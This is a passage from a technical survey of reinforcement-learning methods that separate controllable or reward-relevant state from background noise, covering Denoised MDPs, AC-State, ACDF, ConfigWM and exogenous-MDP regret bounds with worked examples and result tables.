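In the 64-observation task, a noise bit that flips by itself with probability 0.1 adds 0.325 nats of surprise per step on average. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the penalty for tracking the bit is 0.325 per step in $x$ but only 0.08 in $y$, so the model should put it in $y$. A noise bit that responds to actions doesn't fit in $y$ but can go in $z$ with the same low penalty. The core state has to stay in $x$, because $y$ cannot respond to actions and $z$ cannot affect the reward.

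Wang and colleagues ran experiments on simulated robots and a simulated desk with a robot arm. They found that policies trained this way beat those trained on raw observations or with earlier methods. The model also helped with estimating the positions of a robot's joints, a task that involved no control.

### Can data settle the split?

Even with unlimited data, two models might reconstruct every image and predict every reward equally well but divide the latent state differently. The division is *identifiable* if only one fits the data, up to relabelling.

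An original example shows what can go wrong. A robot moves a cup to the left or right side of a table and never fails, and a lamp beside it flickers by itself. The natural description records the cup's side and whether the lamp is on. Another records the cup's side and whether the cup and lamp "match", meaning that the cup is on the left and the lamp is on, or the cup is on the right and the lamp is off. Either description is enough to redraw the scene. But "match" changes whenever the robot moves the cup, so the robot controls the irrelevant variable in the second description, unlike the lamp in the first.

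Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, give conditions that remove this ambiguity. They divide the latent state into four blocks, according to whether actions directly affect a variable and whether the variable is relevant to reward, meaning that it can influence present or future reward. The relevant blocks may depend on each other's past values but not on the irrelevant blocks, while the irrelevant blocks may depend on the past values of all four. Given the previous state and action, the four blocks are independent of each other.

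Their theorem concerns the mapping

$$(o_t, R_t) = f(s^r_t, s^{\bar r}_t, \eta_t),$$

where $s^r_t$ contains the relevant variables, $s^{\bar r}_t$ the irrelevant ones, $R_t$ the discounted total of present and future rewards, and $\eta_t$ whatever else influences that total. It makes two assumptions about $f$ in addition to the four-block structure:

- $f$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the image and the future rewards together determine every latent variable.
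- The *Jacobian* of $f$, the table of how strongly each output responds to each latent variable, varies enough from state to state. A linear $f$ fails this test, because its Jacobian is constant.

Each block is then identifiable as a whole. The model may mix a car's speed with its position, since both belong to the same block, but it cannot mix either with the scenery. The theorem applies only to quantities that vary smoothly, so it doesn't cover the position of a cup that can be in only one of two places.

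In training, Liu and colleagues increase the information that the relevant blocks carry about $R_t$, given the recent actions and the previous relevant state, and reduce the information that the irrelevant blocks carry about it. This would go wrong if a lamp lit up in the same image in which a reward arrives. In the four-state task, the expected reward after taking $a_0$ in $c_0$ is 0.82, but the lamp shows whether a reward actually arrived. The lamp therefore carries extra information about $R_t$, and training would push it into the relevant part. Liu and colleagues' model excludes such lamps because it allows each latent variable to depend only on the previous step.

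Liu and colleagues also dispute the claim by Wang and colleagues that an agent needs only what is both controllable and relevant. Their example is a driver who can't steer the surrounding cars but has to watch them, particularly since they may yield or block the way when the driver cuts in. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Liu and colleagues count a variable as controllable only if an action affects it directly, whereas a Denoised MDP has to put anything that influences or reacts to the driver's car into $x$, including the other cars. The real difference is that a Denoised MDP doesn't separate the driver's car from the others, while the four-block model does and gives both to the policy.

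Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning*, reply that an agent has no need for four separate blocks. It only has to separate the state from the noise. In the cup example, both descriptions contain the cup's side, so if the reward depends only on the cup, they lead to the same best policy. Cao and colleagues replace the four-block structure with conditions on an estimated state $\hat{s}$ and estimated noise $\hat{z}$:

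$$p(o' \mid a, o) = p(\hat{s}' \mid a, \hat{s})\; p(\hat{z}' \mid \hat{z}), \qquad R(o, a, o') = \hat{R}(\hat{s}, a, \hat{s}').$$

The first condition preserves the transitions and the second preserves the rewards. In addition, no two true states may have the same value under every policy, since such states would be redundant. If each image reveals the state and the noise, $\hat{s}$ matches the true state one to one.

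The proof also requires the estimated state to have no redundancy. Otherwise a model could keep all 64 observations of the running example as separate states, leave $\hat{z}$ empty, and still preserve every transition and reward. Cao and colleagues suggest limiting the size of $\hat{s}$ to prevent this, which works only if the designer knows roughly how large the true state is.

The first condition excludes noise that is affected by actions. A second proposition requires only that the noise not help predict the next state once the current state is known. The noise in a redundantly observable MDP meets this requirement even when actions or rewards affect it.

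Cao and colleagues extend the result to partially observable problems by using beliefs instead of states. Here the noise cannot be independent of the state, even if the two never interact. If a blurred shape could be either a cup or a shadow, evidence that it is a shadow is also evidence that it isn't the cup. Their model therefore lets the belief about noise depend on the belief about the state. Both groups report better results than Denoised MDPs on simulated robot tasks, but good returns don't show that a trained network has learned the division a theorem guarantees.

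### Learning from several environments

Changes in the surroundings can also help identify distractions. If a robot washes dishes in several kitchens, the wallpaper changes but the way to clean a plate doesn't. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) uses such changes to separate causes of reward from variables that merely accompany it. The method looks for a representation from which the same predictor is best in every training environment. The lamp that lights up after rewards would fail this test if its wiring differed between environments, because the relation between the lamp and future reward would change.

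The analysis assumes that all environments share the same underlying states, transitions and rewards, that one image is enough to identify the state, and that each environment differs through an intervention on a single observed variable. The main theorem states that a valid abstraction keeps the variables that enter the reward and all their *ancestors*, which are the variables that influence them directly or through other variables. The resulting abstraction is a bisimulation in every environment. In CartPole, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the immediate reward. Predicting later rewards also requires both velocities, since they determine the next position and angle.

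For representations that are only approximately right, the error in the value of any action is at most

$$\frac{J_R + \gamma L J_D}{1 - \gamma},$$

where $J_R$ and $J_D$ are the largest errors in predicting the reward and the next latent state, and $L$ limits how fast values can change between nearby latent states. With $\gamma = 0.95$, $L = 1$ and both errors at 0.01, the bound is $0.0195/0.05 = 0.39$. Small errors can thus add up to much larger ones over many steps, and the largest error anywhere is hard to measure in practice.

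One environment may not be enough to find the smallest valid set of variables, so someone has to supply the method with environments that differ in the right ways. If every training kitchen had the same wallpaper, the robot couldn't learn to ignore the wallpaper by comparing them.

### Attention before encoding

Newer methods filter the image before encoding it, because compressing an image mixes the robot and background in the same numbers, which makes them hard to separate. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) divides a 64 × 64 image into an 8 × 8 grid and uses the previous latent state to give each cell a probability of attention. It draws a random mask from these probabilities, darkens the cells that receive little attention, and encodes what remains. It then reconstructs only the masked image, so storing what the mask removed has no benefit.

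TaskSense keeps its mask small by penalising the total amount of attention. This penalty alone would favour a mask that hides everything, so TaskSense also has to predict the agent's last action from the change between successive masked images. The mask therefore learns what to keep from the action rather than the reward.

Islam and Huber compared TaskSense with DreamerV3 on six simulated control tasks, with five training runs each. With a new random photograph behind the robot at every step, TaskSense had an average return of 490, compared with 397 for DreamerV3. On plain backgrounds, TaskSense did worse, with 708 compared with 777. Most of that gap came from two running tasks, including one where TaskSense had a return of 474 and DreamerV3 had 724. Both methods failed on two of the tasks with distractions. On one of these, which requires a cart to swing up a pole, TaskSense had a return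 of 140 and DreamerV3 had 125, although both had about 850 or more on a plain background.

STARWM, the model that Zhang and colleagues tested on NoisyShape, uses attention to split the image into two streams. One goes into the world model, and the other helps redraw the background and isn't used in planning. Errors in redrawing the image cannot change where the attention goes. In the default version, the attention learns from two tasks that don't involve reward: predicting the action, and telling successive images from unrelated ones. A second version, STARWM-R, also learns to predict the reward from the attended regions.

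On NoisyShape, the default version kept the shape's type almost perfectly over 15 predicted steps, and a probe identified the background no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues then tested several methods on six control tasks with video backgrounds, playing the frames either in order or at random. The table gives simple averages across the six tasks. R2-Dreamer is a recent method that doesn't redraw images.

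| Method | Video in order | Random frames |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 165 | 247 |
| Denoised MDP | 96 | 109 |
| R2-Dreamer | 574 | 140 |
| STARWM | 437 | 472 |
| STARWM-R | 538 | 542 |

Without distractions, DreamerV3 averaged 826. All the methods trained three times as long on ordered video as on random frames, so the columns aren't directly comparable. Each result comes from only three runs.

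The Denoised MDP did worse than DreamerV3, which has no filter. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between reconstructing the whole image and separating it into parts within one latent state. Their settings may also be responsible, since they ran the Denoised MDP with its recommended defaults, and its performance depends on how heavily it penalizes $x$. Either way, the success that Wang and colleagues reported did not carry over to these backgrounds.

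R2-Dreamer's performance depended heavily on the kind of noise: it did best of all on ordered video but collapsed on random frames. The default STARWM did worse on ordered video than on random frames, though the difference was smaller. Ordered video is as consistent from one image to the next as the robot is, so a model that has to recognise successive images attends to both the robot and the video.

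Reward helped most when the agent did not directly control the important object. On the pole task with ordered video, adding reward prediction raised STARWM's return from 308 to 771. On a task where a cup must catch a ball on a string, it raised the return from 114 to 304. Zhang and colleagues say reward "fixes" the failure with the ball, but 304 is still far below the 965 that DreamerV3 earned on this task with a plain background. The ball is tiny on an 8 × 8 grid, and the agent may have had few rewards to learn from because it gets one only when the ball is in the cup.

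### Rare rewards and new goals

The losses of the three earlier methods show why rare rewards are a problem. If every reward so far has been zero, an encoder trained by deep bisimulation can reach zero loss by giving all images the same latent state, since neither their rewards nor the latent states that follow differ. In TIA, a predictor that always predicts zero is correct for both branches, so the loss doesn't require the relevant branch to represent the robot. In a Denoised MDP, the solution with the lowest loss leaves $x$ empty and stores both robot and background in $z$. Wang and colleagues also describe a version without $z$, which would still have to keep the robot in $x$ because actions cannot affect $y$, but it would also keep the bird in the curtain example.

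TaskSense predicts actions, which gives the agent something to learn from before any reward arrives. Islam and Huber acknowledge that this treats whatever helps predict the action as relevant to the task. Predicting actions gives the agent no reason to attend to a target that stands still. When a robot arm had to reach a fixed target in front of an ordered video, the default STARWM earned 391, while the version that also predicted reward earned 789.

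Even an agent with plenty of reward has trouble when its goal changes. If its encoder has learned to remove birds from images and the new goal is to photograph them, practice with the old latent states won't help, and the agent has to retrain the encoder.

### Distractors that look like the target

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, make the goal an input to the encoder. Their model, ConfigWM, takes an image and a short text such as "red ball" and produces a latent state for the named object. Changing the text changes what the model represents, without retraining.

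They tested it with distractors that resemble the target, which are harder to filter out than a video background. In Two-Room, the agent moves a ball between two rooms. In Push-T, it pushes a T-shaped block into position, and in OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. The researchers added up to eight extra balls, blocks or arms in different colours, copied from other recordings of the same task, so each distractor moved as a real target might. The comparison method, DINOv2-WM, uses the same world model and planner but a general-purpose image encoder that receives no text. Both world models were trained with the same number of distractors as in the test. The table shows how often each method reached the goal, in percent.

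| Environment | Random actions | DINOv2-WM with 0, 1 and 8 distractors | ConfigWM with 0, 1 and 8 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 30 | 98, 93, 53 | 97, 97, 94 |
| Push-T | 4 | 59, 11, 4 | 49, 47, 36 |
| OGBench-Cube | 53 | 81, 53, 53 | 83, 74, 68 |

Adding one extra block to Push-T sharply reduced the ordinary model's performance. LeWM, a world model that trains its own encoder, fell even further, from 81% to 4%. It was trained with such distractors throughout, so exposure alone was not enough for it to learn which block mattered.

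Shen and colleagues report that ConfigWM keeps, on average, 84% of its original success rate with eight distractors. This average overstates its robustness, because random actions already succeed 53% of the time on OGBench-Cube. ConfigWM's lead over random actions there fell from 30 percentage points to 15. ConfigWM also did much worse than LeWM on Push-T without distractors, succeeding 49% of the time compared with LeWM's 81%.

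The text controls what the model uses to plan. When the researchers named the wrong object, the average success rate with distractors fell from 68% to 32%, close to the 29% achieved by random actions.

ConfigWM had an advantage over the other models because its encoder learned from 57 million examples that paired a cluttered image and a text with a clean image of the right answer. These examples came from the same three environments and included the same kinds of distractor. The method uses no reward, so someone has to know in advance which object matters and be able to name it. For real videos, Shen and colleagues propose having a language model suggest irrelevant objects and an image editor insert them, with the original image as the clean answer. Encoders trained on such pairs responded less to the inserted objects, but the researchers did not test these encoders in planning.

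## Finding what the agent can control without using reward

Even if an agent has never received a reward and nobody has told it which object is important, it can use the record of its own actions to train an inverse model, which infers an action from the images before and after it. A passing cloud looks the same whichever action the agent took, so it doesn't help the model infer the action, and an encoder trained only for this task doesn't need to record it.

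GOEI also predicts actions, but in combination with reward. Methods that don't use reward have a different target, the *control-endogenous state*. This is the smallest part of the state that captures everything the agent's actions can influence and everything that affects what those actions do. For a robot arm, Lamb and colleagues include both an object that the arm can push and an obstacle that blocks it.

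### Why one step is not enough

In an example adapted from Lamb and colleagues, an agent on the ring of six positions can move down by one, stay, or move up by one. Staying once changes whether the agent will be at an even or an odd position at a given time, so the control-endogenous state has to distinguish all six positions, instead of the three it distinguishes in the original version without a "stay" action.

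Suppose an encoder merges opposite positions into the groups {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Staying leaves the group unchanged. Moving up leads from {0, 3} to {1, 4}, then to {2, 5} and back to {0, 3}, and moving down reverses the order. Any two successive groups therefore identify the action. A one-step inverse model makes no mistakes with these three groups, so training it does not push the encoder to separate all six positions.

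Now suppose the model has to predict the first of two actions from the agent's position before the first action and its position after the second. The agent starts at 0 and chooses each action at random.

| Final position | Pairs of actions that lead there | Possible first actions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | down, down | down |
| 5 | down, stay; stay, down | down or stay |
| 0 | stay, stay; up, down; down, up | any |
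| 1 | up, stay; stay, up | up or stay |
| 2 | up, up | up |

If positions 1 and 4 are merged, three pairs of actions lead to their group, and each pair begins with a different action. The same is true of 2 and 5. The merged groups give no information about the first action, so the uncertainty stays at $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ nats. With six separate positions, the uncertainty falls to 0.67 nats on average, so a model trained on two-step predictions predicts better if it keeps opposite positions separate.

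### Eliminating paths that lead to the same state

Efroni and colleagues used longer predictions in an algorithm called Path Predictive Elimination (PPE), where a path is a fixed sequence of actions. The agent needs only one path to each endogenous state, but with four actions there are more than a million paths of length ten. Microsoft's *PPE*, the researchers' own explanation, describes how the algorithm keeps the list of paths short.

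In round $h$, the agent has a list of paths of length $h$. It picks one at random, follows it to the end, and saves the last observation with the path's number. After many repetitions, it trains a classifier to predict the path from the observation. If two paths end in the same endogenous state, the classifier can't distinguish them and gives both a high probability, so PPE deletes one. It then extends every remaining path by each possible action and starts the next round. The classifier is also a decoder, because it assigns each observation to the remaining path that most probably led there.

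On the ring, starting from position 0, PPE would keep all three paths in the first round and five of nine in the second. In the third, its 15 paths would reach all six positions, so it would keep six. After that, it would compare at most 18 paths per round, even though there are 59,049 paths of length ten. Any ducks beside the ring would move in the same way whichever path the agent followed, so they would not help the classifier.

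PPE does all of this without reward, so the agent can store the paths and the decoder and use them for whatever reward it receives later. The proof that a small amount of data is enough assumes that the endogenous state changes almost deterministically and that each observation reveals it. PPE also requires every episode to start from the same endogenous state, as Lamb and colleagues point out, because it replays its paths without checking where they have led. A robot that works continuously doesn't return to the same starting state in this way. Microsoft lists learning from one long episode and performance on real-world problems among the open questions.

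### Predicting the first of several actions

Lamb and colleagues designed their own algorithm, AC-State, to learn from one long run. It trains an encoder $f$, which assigns each observation $x$ to one of a finite number of states, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log P\bigl(a_t \mid f(x_t), f(x_{t+k});\, k\bigr).$$

The number of steps $k$ varies at random between 1 and a maximum $K$, and the model takes $k$ as an input. The model predicts only the first action, as in the two-step example, and often can't do so with certainty.

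Bayes' rule shows why noise drops out. Let $s$ and $s'$ be the endogenous states at the two times, and let $\pi$ be the policy that collected the data. The best possible prediction is

$$P(a \mid x, x';\, k) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a;\, k)}{\sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, b;\, k)}.$$

The probability of the change in the noise is the same for every action, so it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels.

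The formula shows that the encoder can ignore the noise, but an encoder that passed on the whole image would predict actions equally well. AC-State therefore looks for the encoder with the fewest states among those that predict best. In practice, it uses two *information bottlenecks*. One penalises the amount of information that passes through the encoder, and the other replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a limited list of learned codes.

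Lamb and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, this procedure recovers the control-endogenous state under four main conditions:

- The endogenous state changes deterministically. The four-state task, where each action has its usual effect only 90% of the time, falls outside the guarantee.
- There are finitely many endogenous states, and the agent can get from any one to any other in at most $D$ steps. The number $D$ is called the *diameter*. This excludes a robot that can damage itself or get stuck for good.
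- The agent's behaviour does not depend on the noise. If a robot turned left whenever it saw a duck, the duck would help to predict the action, and the encoder would store it. Random behaviour satisfies this condition.
- The agent tries every action in every endogenous state often enough.

The researchers tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moved at random among nine positions in a 3 × 3 grid, with walls between some of them. They collected 14,000 camera images in six hours. The background included a television, flashing lights, toy drinking birds and people moving around. The table shows how often a probe identified the arm's true position from the learned state, and the error in the transition probabilities computed from the learned states.

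| Method | Position identified (%) | Transition error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the image | 20.8 | 82.2 |
| Predicting the next image | 21.3 | 76.4 |
| Contrastive learning | 33.1 | 66.1 |
| One-step inverse model | 86.8 | 16.6 |
| AC-State | 99.8 | 0.5 |

The one-step inverse model ignored the television, as AC-State did, but it merged the three positions in the middle row. Because of the walls, this is the same kind of mistake as merging opposite positions on the ring.

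In a second experiment, the image showed nine mazes, each with its own agent, and the learner controlled only one of the agents. The other eight looked the same and moved at random. AC-State identified the state of the controlled agent almost perfectly from 3,000 samples. Lamb and colleagues then added actions that sent the agent back to its starting point. If a third of all actions do this, an agent that acts at random has about a 0.03% chance of going 20 steps without a reset. AC-State used the states it had learned so far to plan routes to places it had rarely visited. Within 25,000 samples, it reached all 68 states and learned their transitions without error. The same procedure with the three image-based methods reached 20 to 25 states.

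However, AC-State used 77 codes for the 68 states, so it did not find the smallest possible description. When the researchers limited it to 70 codes, the transition error was 4.4%, and with 50 codes it was 25.4%. A designer who doesn't know the true number of states does better to allow too many codes than too few.

The last test used a simulator built from images of real houses. An agent took 20,000 random steps between viewpoints. At each viewpoint it received 12 images, covering all directions, while the camera tilted at random to one of three elevations. AC-State identified the viewpoint more accurately than the three image-based methods and retained the least information about the elevation. But the "action" it had to predict was the viewpoint the agent moved to next, so the training labels already identified places in the house. Predicting moves such as "left" or "forward" would have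 been a harder test.

### Horizons that are too short, and states that take turns

In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found two errors in the theory. Lamb and colleagues had assumed that predictions over at most $D$ steps are enough. But to separate two states, the model needs a starting point from which the agent can reach both in exactly the same number of steps. Otherwise, $k$ alone is enough to identify which of the two the agent has reached. Levine and colleagues call the smallest such number of steps the *witness distance*, and it can exceed the diameter $D$.

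Their example has four states. The agent has a choice only at $a$, where one action starts the short loop $a \to d \to a$ and the other starts the long loop $a \to b \to c \to a$. Getting from any state to any other takes at most three steps. In the first three steps from $a$, the agent can be in $d$ only after one or three steps and in $c$ only after two, so no step count allows both. An encoder trained on up to three steps can therefore merge $c$ and $d$ without predicting any worse. After four steps, the agent can be in either state. It is in $c$ if it completed the short loop and then started the long one, and in $d$ if it completed the long loop and then started the short one. Telling $c$ and $d$ apart doesn't help to predict the first action until this fourth step.

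Levine and colleagues proved that a finite witness distance is never more than $2D^2 + D$. For a diameter of $D = 10$, predictions may therefore have to cover up to 210 steps instead of 10. The worst cases they constructed need roughly $D^2/2$ steps, so no bound proportional to $D$ can hold in every case.

The other error occurs in periodic environments, where the agent can return to a state only after multiples of some fixed number of steps. Suppose both loops take three steps, $a \to b \to c \to a$ and $a \to d \to e \to a$. The agent can be in $b$ only one step after leaving $a$, and in $c$ only two steps after. No state leads to both in the same number of steps, so the witness distance is infinite, and AC-State merges $b$ with $c$ and $d$ with $e$ however far ahead it looks. The merged states identify which loop the agent is in but not when it will return to $a$.

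The repaired algorithm, ACDF, uses a longer horizon and adds a *latent forward model*, which predicts the next learned state from the current one and the action. If $b$ and $c$ share a state, the forward model cannot predict whether the next state will be that same state or $a$. Training to reduce this error pushes the encoder to separate $b$ and $c$. Levine and colleagues proved that every encoder that minimises the combined loss is correct. Such an encoder may still leave out a periodic variable that the agent cannot influence, such as the parity on the ring without a "stay" action.

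In a version of the nine-maze task, AC-State and ACDF both learned a usable encoder in all 20 training runs. When the maze was periodic, AC-State succeeded in only one run of 20, while ACDF succeeded in 19. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the failures are "edge cases". AC-State with a horizon of $D$ should work if even one state lets the agent stay where it is, for example by walking into a wall, but a vehicle that can't stop would still need ACDF.

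### Learning from video without action labels

Most recorded video isn't labelled with actions. Without those labels, if two robots move through a scene, the frames don't show which robot's state a learner should learn. Earlier work had proved that learning the control-endogenous state from video without action labels is impossible in general.

*Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (Levine, Stone and Zhang, 2025) shows how to find what an agent controls from videos without action labels, when two agents with different habits have been filmed in the same environment. Whatever the agent controls changes differently in the two sets of videos, while everything else changes in the same way. In the simplest case, each agent takes one step, to the left or to the right. Suppose agent A goes left 70% of the time and agent B 30%. A classifier that guesses which agent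 a final frame came from does best by answering "A" for left and "B" for right, which is correct 70% of the time. The ducks in the background don't help it guess. The best classifier therefore also decodes the agent's position.

The full algorithm, CRAFT, extends this to longer episodes by comparing pairs of successive frames. The amount of data it needs does not depend explicitly on how complicated the noise is. It does require that the two agents behave differently in every endogenous state, that neither reacts to the noise, and that the noise follows the same rules in both sets of videos. If one agent walked in summer and the other in winter, the classifier could tell their videos apart by the snow. So far the researchers have tested CRAFT only on a toy problem.

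*Latent action models*, the kind Lee and colleagues tested on robot videos, differ in that they have no true action to predict. They store the change between two frames in a code, and new background detail can reach the reconstructed second frame only through that code. This is why the wrong robot's appearance leaked into it.

The analysis by Lee and colleagues also identifies what a designer can change. Let $h(s, \xi)$ be the representation of an image with endogenous state $s$ and exogenous state $\xi$. The average size of the noise is the product of how often the exogenous state changes and how strongly the representation responds when it does:

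$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 = P(\xi' \neq \xi)\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert h(s',\xi') - h(s',\xi)\rVert^2 \,\big|\, \xi' \neq \xi\bigr].$$

The environment fixes the first factor. A better image encoder can reduce the second, which reduces the noise in the same proportion. Lee and colleagues also proved that training with a small number of action labels encourages the code to stay the same when only the background differs. In simulations, more frequent background changes led to codes that contained more noise and predicted the true action less accurately. A few labels are therefore worth having even when most videos have none.

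### World models that predict one action at a time

Some recent world models have returned to one-step inverse models. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, train an encoder, a forward model and an inverse model together, without redrawing images or using reward:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forward}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{inverse}}.$$

The inverse loss keeps the encoder from mapping every image to the same latent state, because identical latent states contain no information about the action.

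In their simplest test, each action moves a dot on a white canvas by some distance in two directions. The latent state had room for 64 dimensions, but nearly all its variation fell into two. The number of dimensions in use did not increase when the researchers added a second dot that moved by itself, but it rose to four when the agent controlled both dots independently.

Ivashkov and colleagues say that the guarantees for multi-step inverse models don't carry over to their method, which uses continuous states and a single step. The ring with a "stay" action shows what can go wrong in principle. If opposite positions are merged into three groups, the groups before and after a step determine the action, and the current group and the action determine the next group. The inverse and forward losses therefore both reach their minimum, although the agent controls all six positions. So adding a forward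 model to a one-step inverse model does not replace multi-step predictions.

*CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) reports a practical weakness in the same method, which it calls SMWM. Distractors can still enter SMWM's latent state, because the whole of that state is used for planning. CF-JEPA divides the latent state into a controllable and an uncontrollable part, each with its own forward model, and only the controllable part's model receives the action. An inverse model has to recover the action from the controllable part, while an adversary removes information about the action from the uncontrollable part. The agent plans with the controllable part alone. The table gives success rates in percent on four tasks, before and after the researchers added two coloured rectangles to the image. LeWM, the model on which CF-JEPA builds, has no inverse model.

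| Task | LeWM: plain, distractors | SMWM: plain, distractors | CF-JEPA: plain, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 86, 7 | 66, 10 | 61, 48 |
| Push-T | 96, 1 | 83, 86 | 78, 87 |
| OGBench-Cube | 74, 42 | 84, 84 | 81, 85 |
| Two-Room | 87, 33 | 99, 98 | 95, 95 |

With two rectangles, the inverse model accounts for most of the gain, and the division matters only on Reacher, where a jointed arm has to reach a target. The division helps more as more distractors are added. SMWM eventually fell to 27% on Push-T and 46% on Two-Room, while CF-JEPA was still at 57% and 82%. On plain backgrounds, both methods did clearly worse than LeWM on Reacher and Push-T. Byrd and colleagues took the plain-background results for LeWM and SMWM from the original papers, which may explain small oddities such as SMWM doing better on Push-T with distractors than without them.

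A third approach leaves the encoder alone and changes how one reads the world model's predictions. Li, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Dueling World Models*, predict the change in the latent state for every available action and subtract the average:

$$u(z,a) = \Delta(z,a) - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a'} \Delta(z,a').$$

Suppose one number in the latent state combines the agent's position with a duck's. The agent's three actions would change its position by −1, 0 and 1, and the duck's movement adds 7 whichever action the agent takes. The predicted changes are therefore 6, 7 and 8. Subtracting their average, 7, leaves −1, 0 and 1, which removes the duck's contribution exactly, whatever its size.

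This addresses a failure that ordinary training curves don't show. In a small grid world, the researchers added as many as 30 cells that changed independently of the agent. The average distance between the predictions for different actions fell from about 1.28 to 0.002, while the overall prediction error kept improving. In 17 of 36 runs on the video game Freeway, the saved model with the lowest error hardly distinguished between actions. The subtraction also recovered the effects of actions from finished models, including one trained with Task Informed Abstractions, without retraining.

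Subtraction fails when the distractor responds to the agent. If the duck adds 10 instead of 7 after the third action, the predicted changes are 6, 7 and 11, and subtracting their mean of 8 leaves −2, −1 and 3. Part of the duck's movement then counts as an effect of the agent's action, as it would in an exogenous block MDP.

### The cost of noise that matters

Some things an agent can't influence are too important to remove. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, give the example of a reservoir. Its water level $l$ changes according to

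$$l_{t+1} = l_t + q_t - a_t,$$

where $q_t$ is the natural inflow and $a_t$ is the amount that the operator releases. The operator can't make it rain, but has to take the rain into account to meet demand without a flood. In an exogenous block MDP, the uncontrollable part may not affect the controllable part at all. Here it may.

Maran and colleagues measure the cost of learning by *regret*, the total reward an agent loses, compared with the best policy, while it learns. Suppose there are $m$ uncontrollable states, $n$ controllable ones and $A$ actions, and the agent learns over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main term of the regret bound for a standard algorithm is $H^2\sqrt{mnAK}$. If the agent already knows how the controllable part works, as with the formula for the water level, the main term falls to

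$$H^2\sqrt{mK}.$$

With 100 water levels and 10 possible releases, it is about 32 times smaller.

The agent also doesn't need to explore. It sees the same rain however much it releases, so its choices don't affect how much it learns about the weather. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, proved a similar result for agents that always take the action that currently looks best. Their bound, $H^2 m\sqrt{K}$, likewise contains neither the number of controllable states nor the number of actions. They also showed that this greedy approach can fail badly if the agent doesn't know its reward function or the rules for the controllable part. It may then never try an action it has wrongly judged to be poor.

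Both bounds still depend on the number of uncontrollable states, $m$, and Maran and colleagues report a lower bound showing that no algorithm can avoid this dependence in general. In the result of Efroni and colleagues, the data requirement does not grow with the number of exogenous states because the agent can ignore irrelevant noise, such as the ducks. Rain affects the agent's decisions, so the agent has to learn its patterns. Mistaking ducks for rain also increases $m$. If the reservoir's operator recorded four irrelevant yes-or-no facts alongside the inflow, $m$ would be 16 times larger, and the main term would grow by a factor of 4 in the bound of Maran and colleagues and by 16 in that of Liang and colleagues.

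### What a state for every goal leaves out

A control-endogenous state is useful for many goals because it is learned without reference to any particular one. Once a robot has a map of the states it can bring about, it can plan a route to any point on the map without learning a new encoder.

The drawback is that the control-endogenous state may be much larger than the core state. For example, a delivery robot might be able to reach 50 places in a building, carry one parcel at a time, and switch each of ten lamps on or off. There are 100 combinations of where the robot is and whether it is carrying a parcel, and 1,024 combinations of lamp settings, so the control-endogenous state has 102,400 values. If the robot's only task is to deliver parcels, and it finds its way equally well in the dark, the 100 combinations of place and parcel are enough. The robot would need reward, or a person's instructions,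 to find out that the lamps don't matter.

The same state can also be too small. Lamb and colleagues say that it is sufficient for optimal behaviour if the reward does not depend on the noise. Suppose the robot has to cross a road with a traffic light. Unlike a barrier that came down on red, the light doesn't change where the robot's actions lead. It therefore makes no difference to the prediction of actions over any number of steps, and a perfect AC-State encoder would discard it. Two images that differ only in the colour of the light would have the same state, so the robot would have to choose the same action for both. More data of the same kind or a longer horizon would not help. The encoder has to learn from the penalty for crossing on red, or from someone who tells it that the light matters.

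## What core states explain about a decision

A robot that has learned from the penalty for crossing on red keeps the traffic light in its state. Its owner can find out why it stopped by looking at its model, which contains the light, the crossing and the penalty, but not the ducks beside the road. Takahashi and colleagues present this as a main advantage of core states and say that explaining an agent is "almost straightforward" once it has learned the smallest state space it needs for its goal.

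### From a small model to an explanation

GOEI argues that the core explains its agent's decisions. The core is the smallest state space that supports optimal behaviour, and its transition diagram shows how each action leads to reward. The agent chooses its actions by solving the Bellman equation on this diagram, so anyone who can follow the diagram can see why the agent acts as it does. A deep neural network may learn an equally good policy, but people can't see from its weights why the policy works.

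Takahashi and colleagues use "smallest" both for the smallest state space that determines the action-reward contingency and for the smallest one that allows optimal behaviour, but these differ in the four-state task. To behave optimally, the agent only has to distinguish two groups, $\{c_0, c_3\}$, where it takes $a_0$, and $\{c_1, c_2\}$, where it takes $a_1$. To predict its rewards, it needs all four core states. The argument requires all four, because explaining a choice involves saying what the other action would have led to.

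A core diagram can also explain an agent's decision only if the agent plans with the core. GOEI's agent does, but it uses Thompson sampling, so it plans with randomly drawn rules. These may still favour the direct route from $c_2$ to $c_3$ after two failures. If the agent takes that route again, a diagram of its average estimates will make the choice look like a mistake. Explaining the choice requires a saved copy of the rules that the agent drew at the time. This problem fades as the agent becomes more certain. A more lasting problem arises with a network that learns from whole observations. It may rely on noise, in which case a core diagram describes the task rather than the agent.

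### Why the agent takes $a_0$ in $c_0$

In $c_0$ both actions have an expected next reward of 0.82, but $a_0$ has a value of 15.48 and $a_1$ has a value of 14.96. The table shows where the difference comes from. For each first action, it lists the expected reward on each of the first four steps if the agent takes the best action afterwards.

| Step | Starting with $a_0$ | Starting with $a_1$ |
|---|---|---|
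| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
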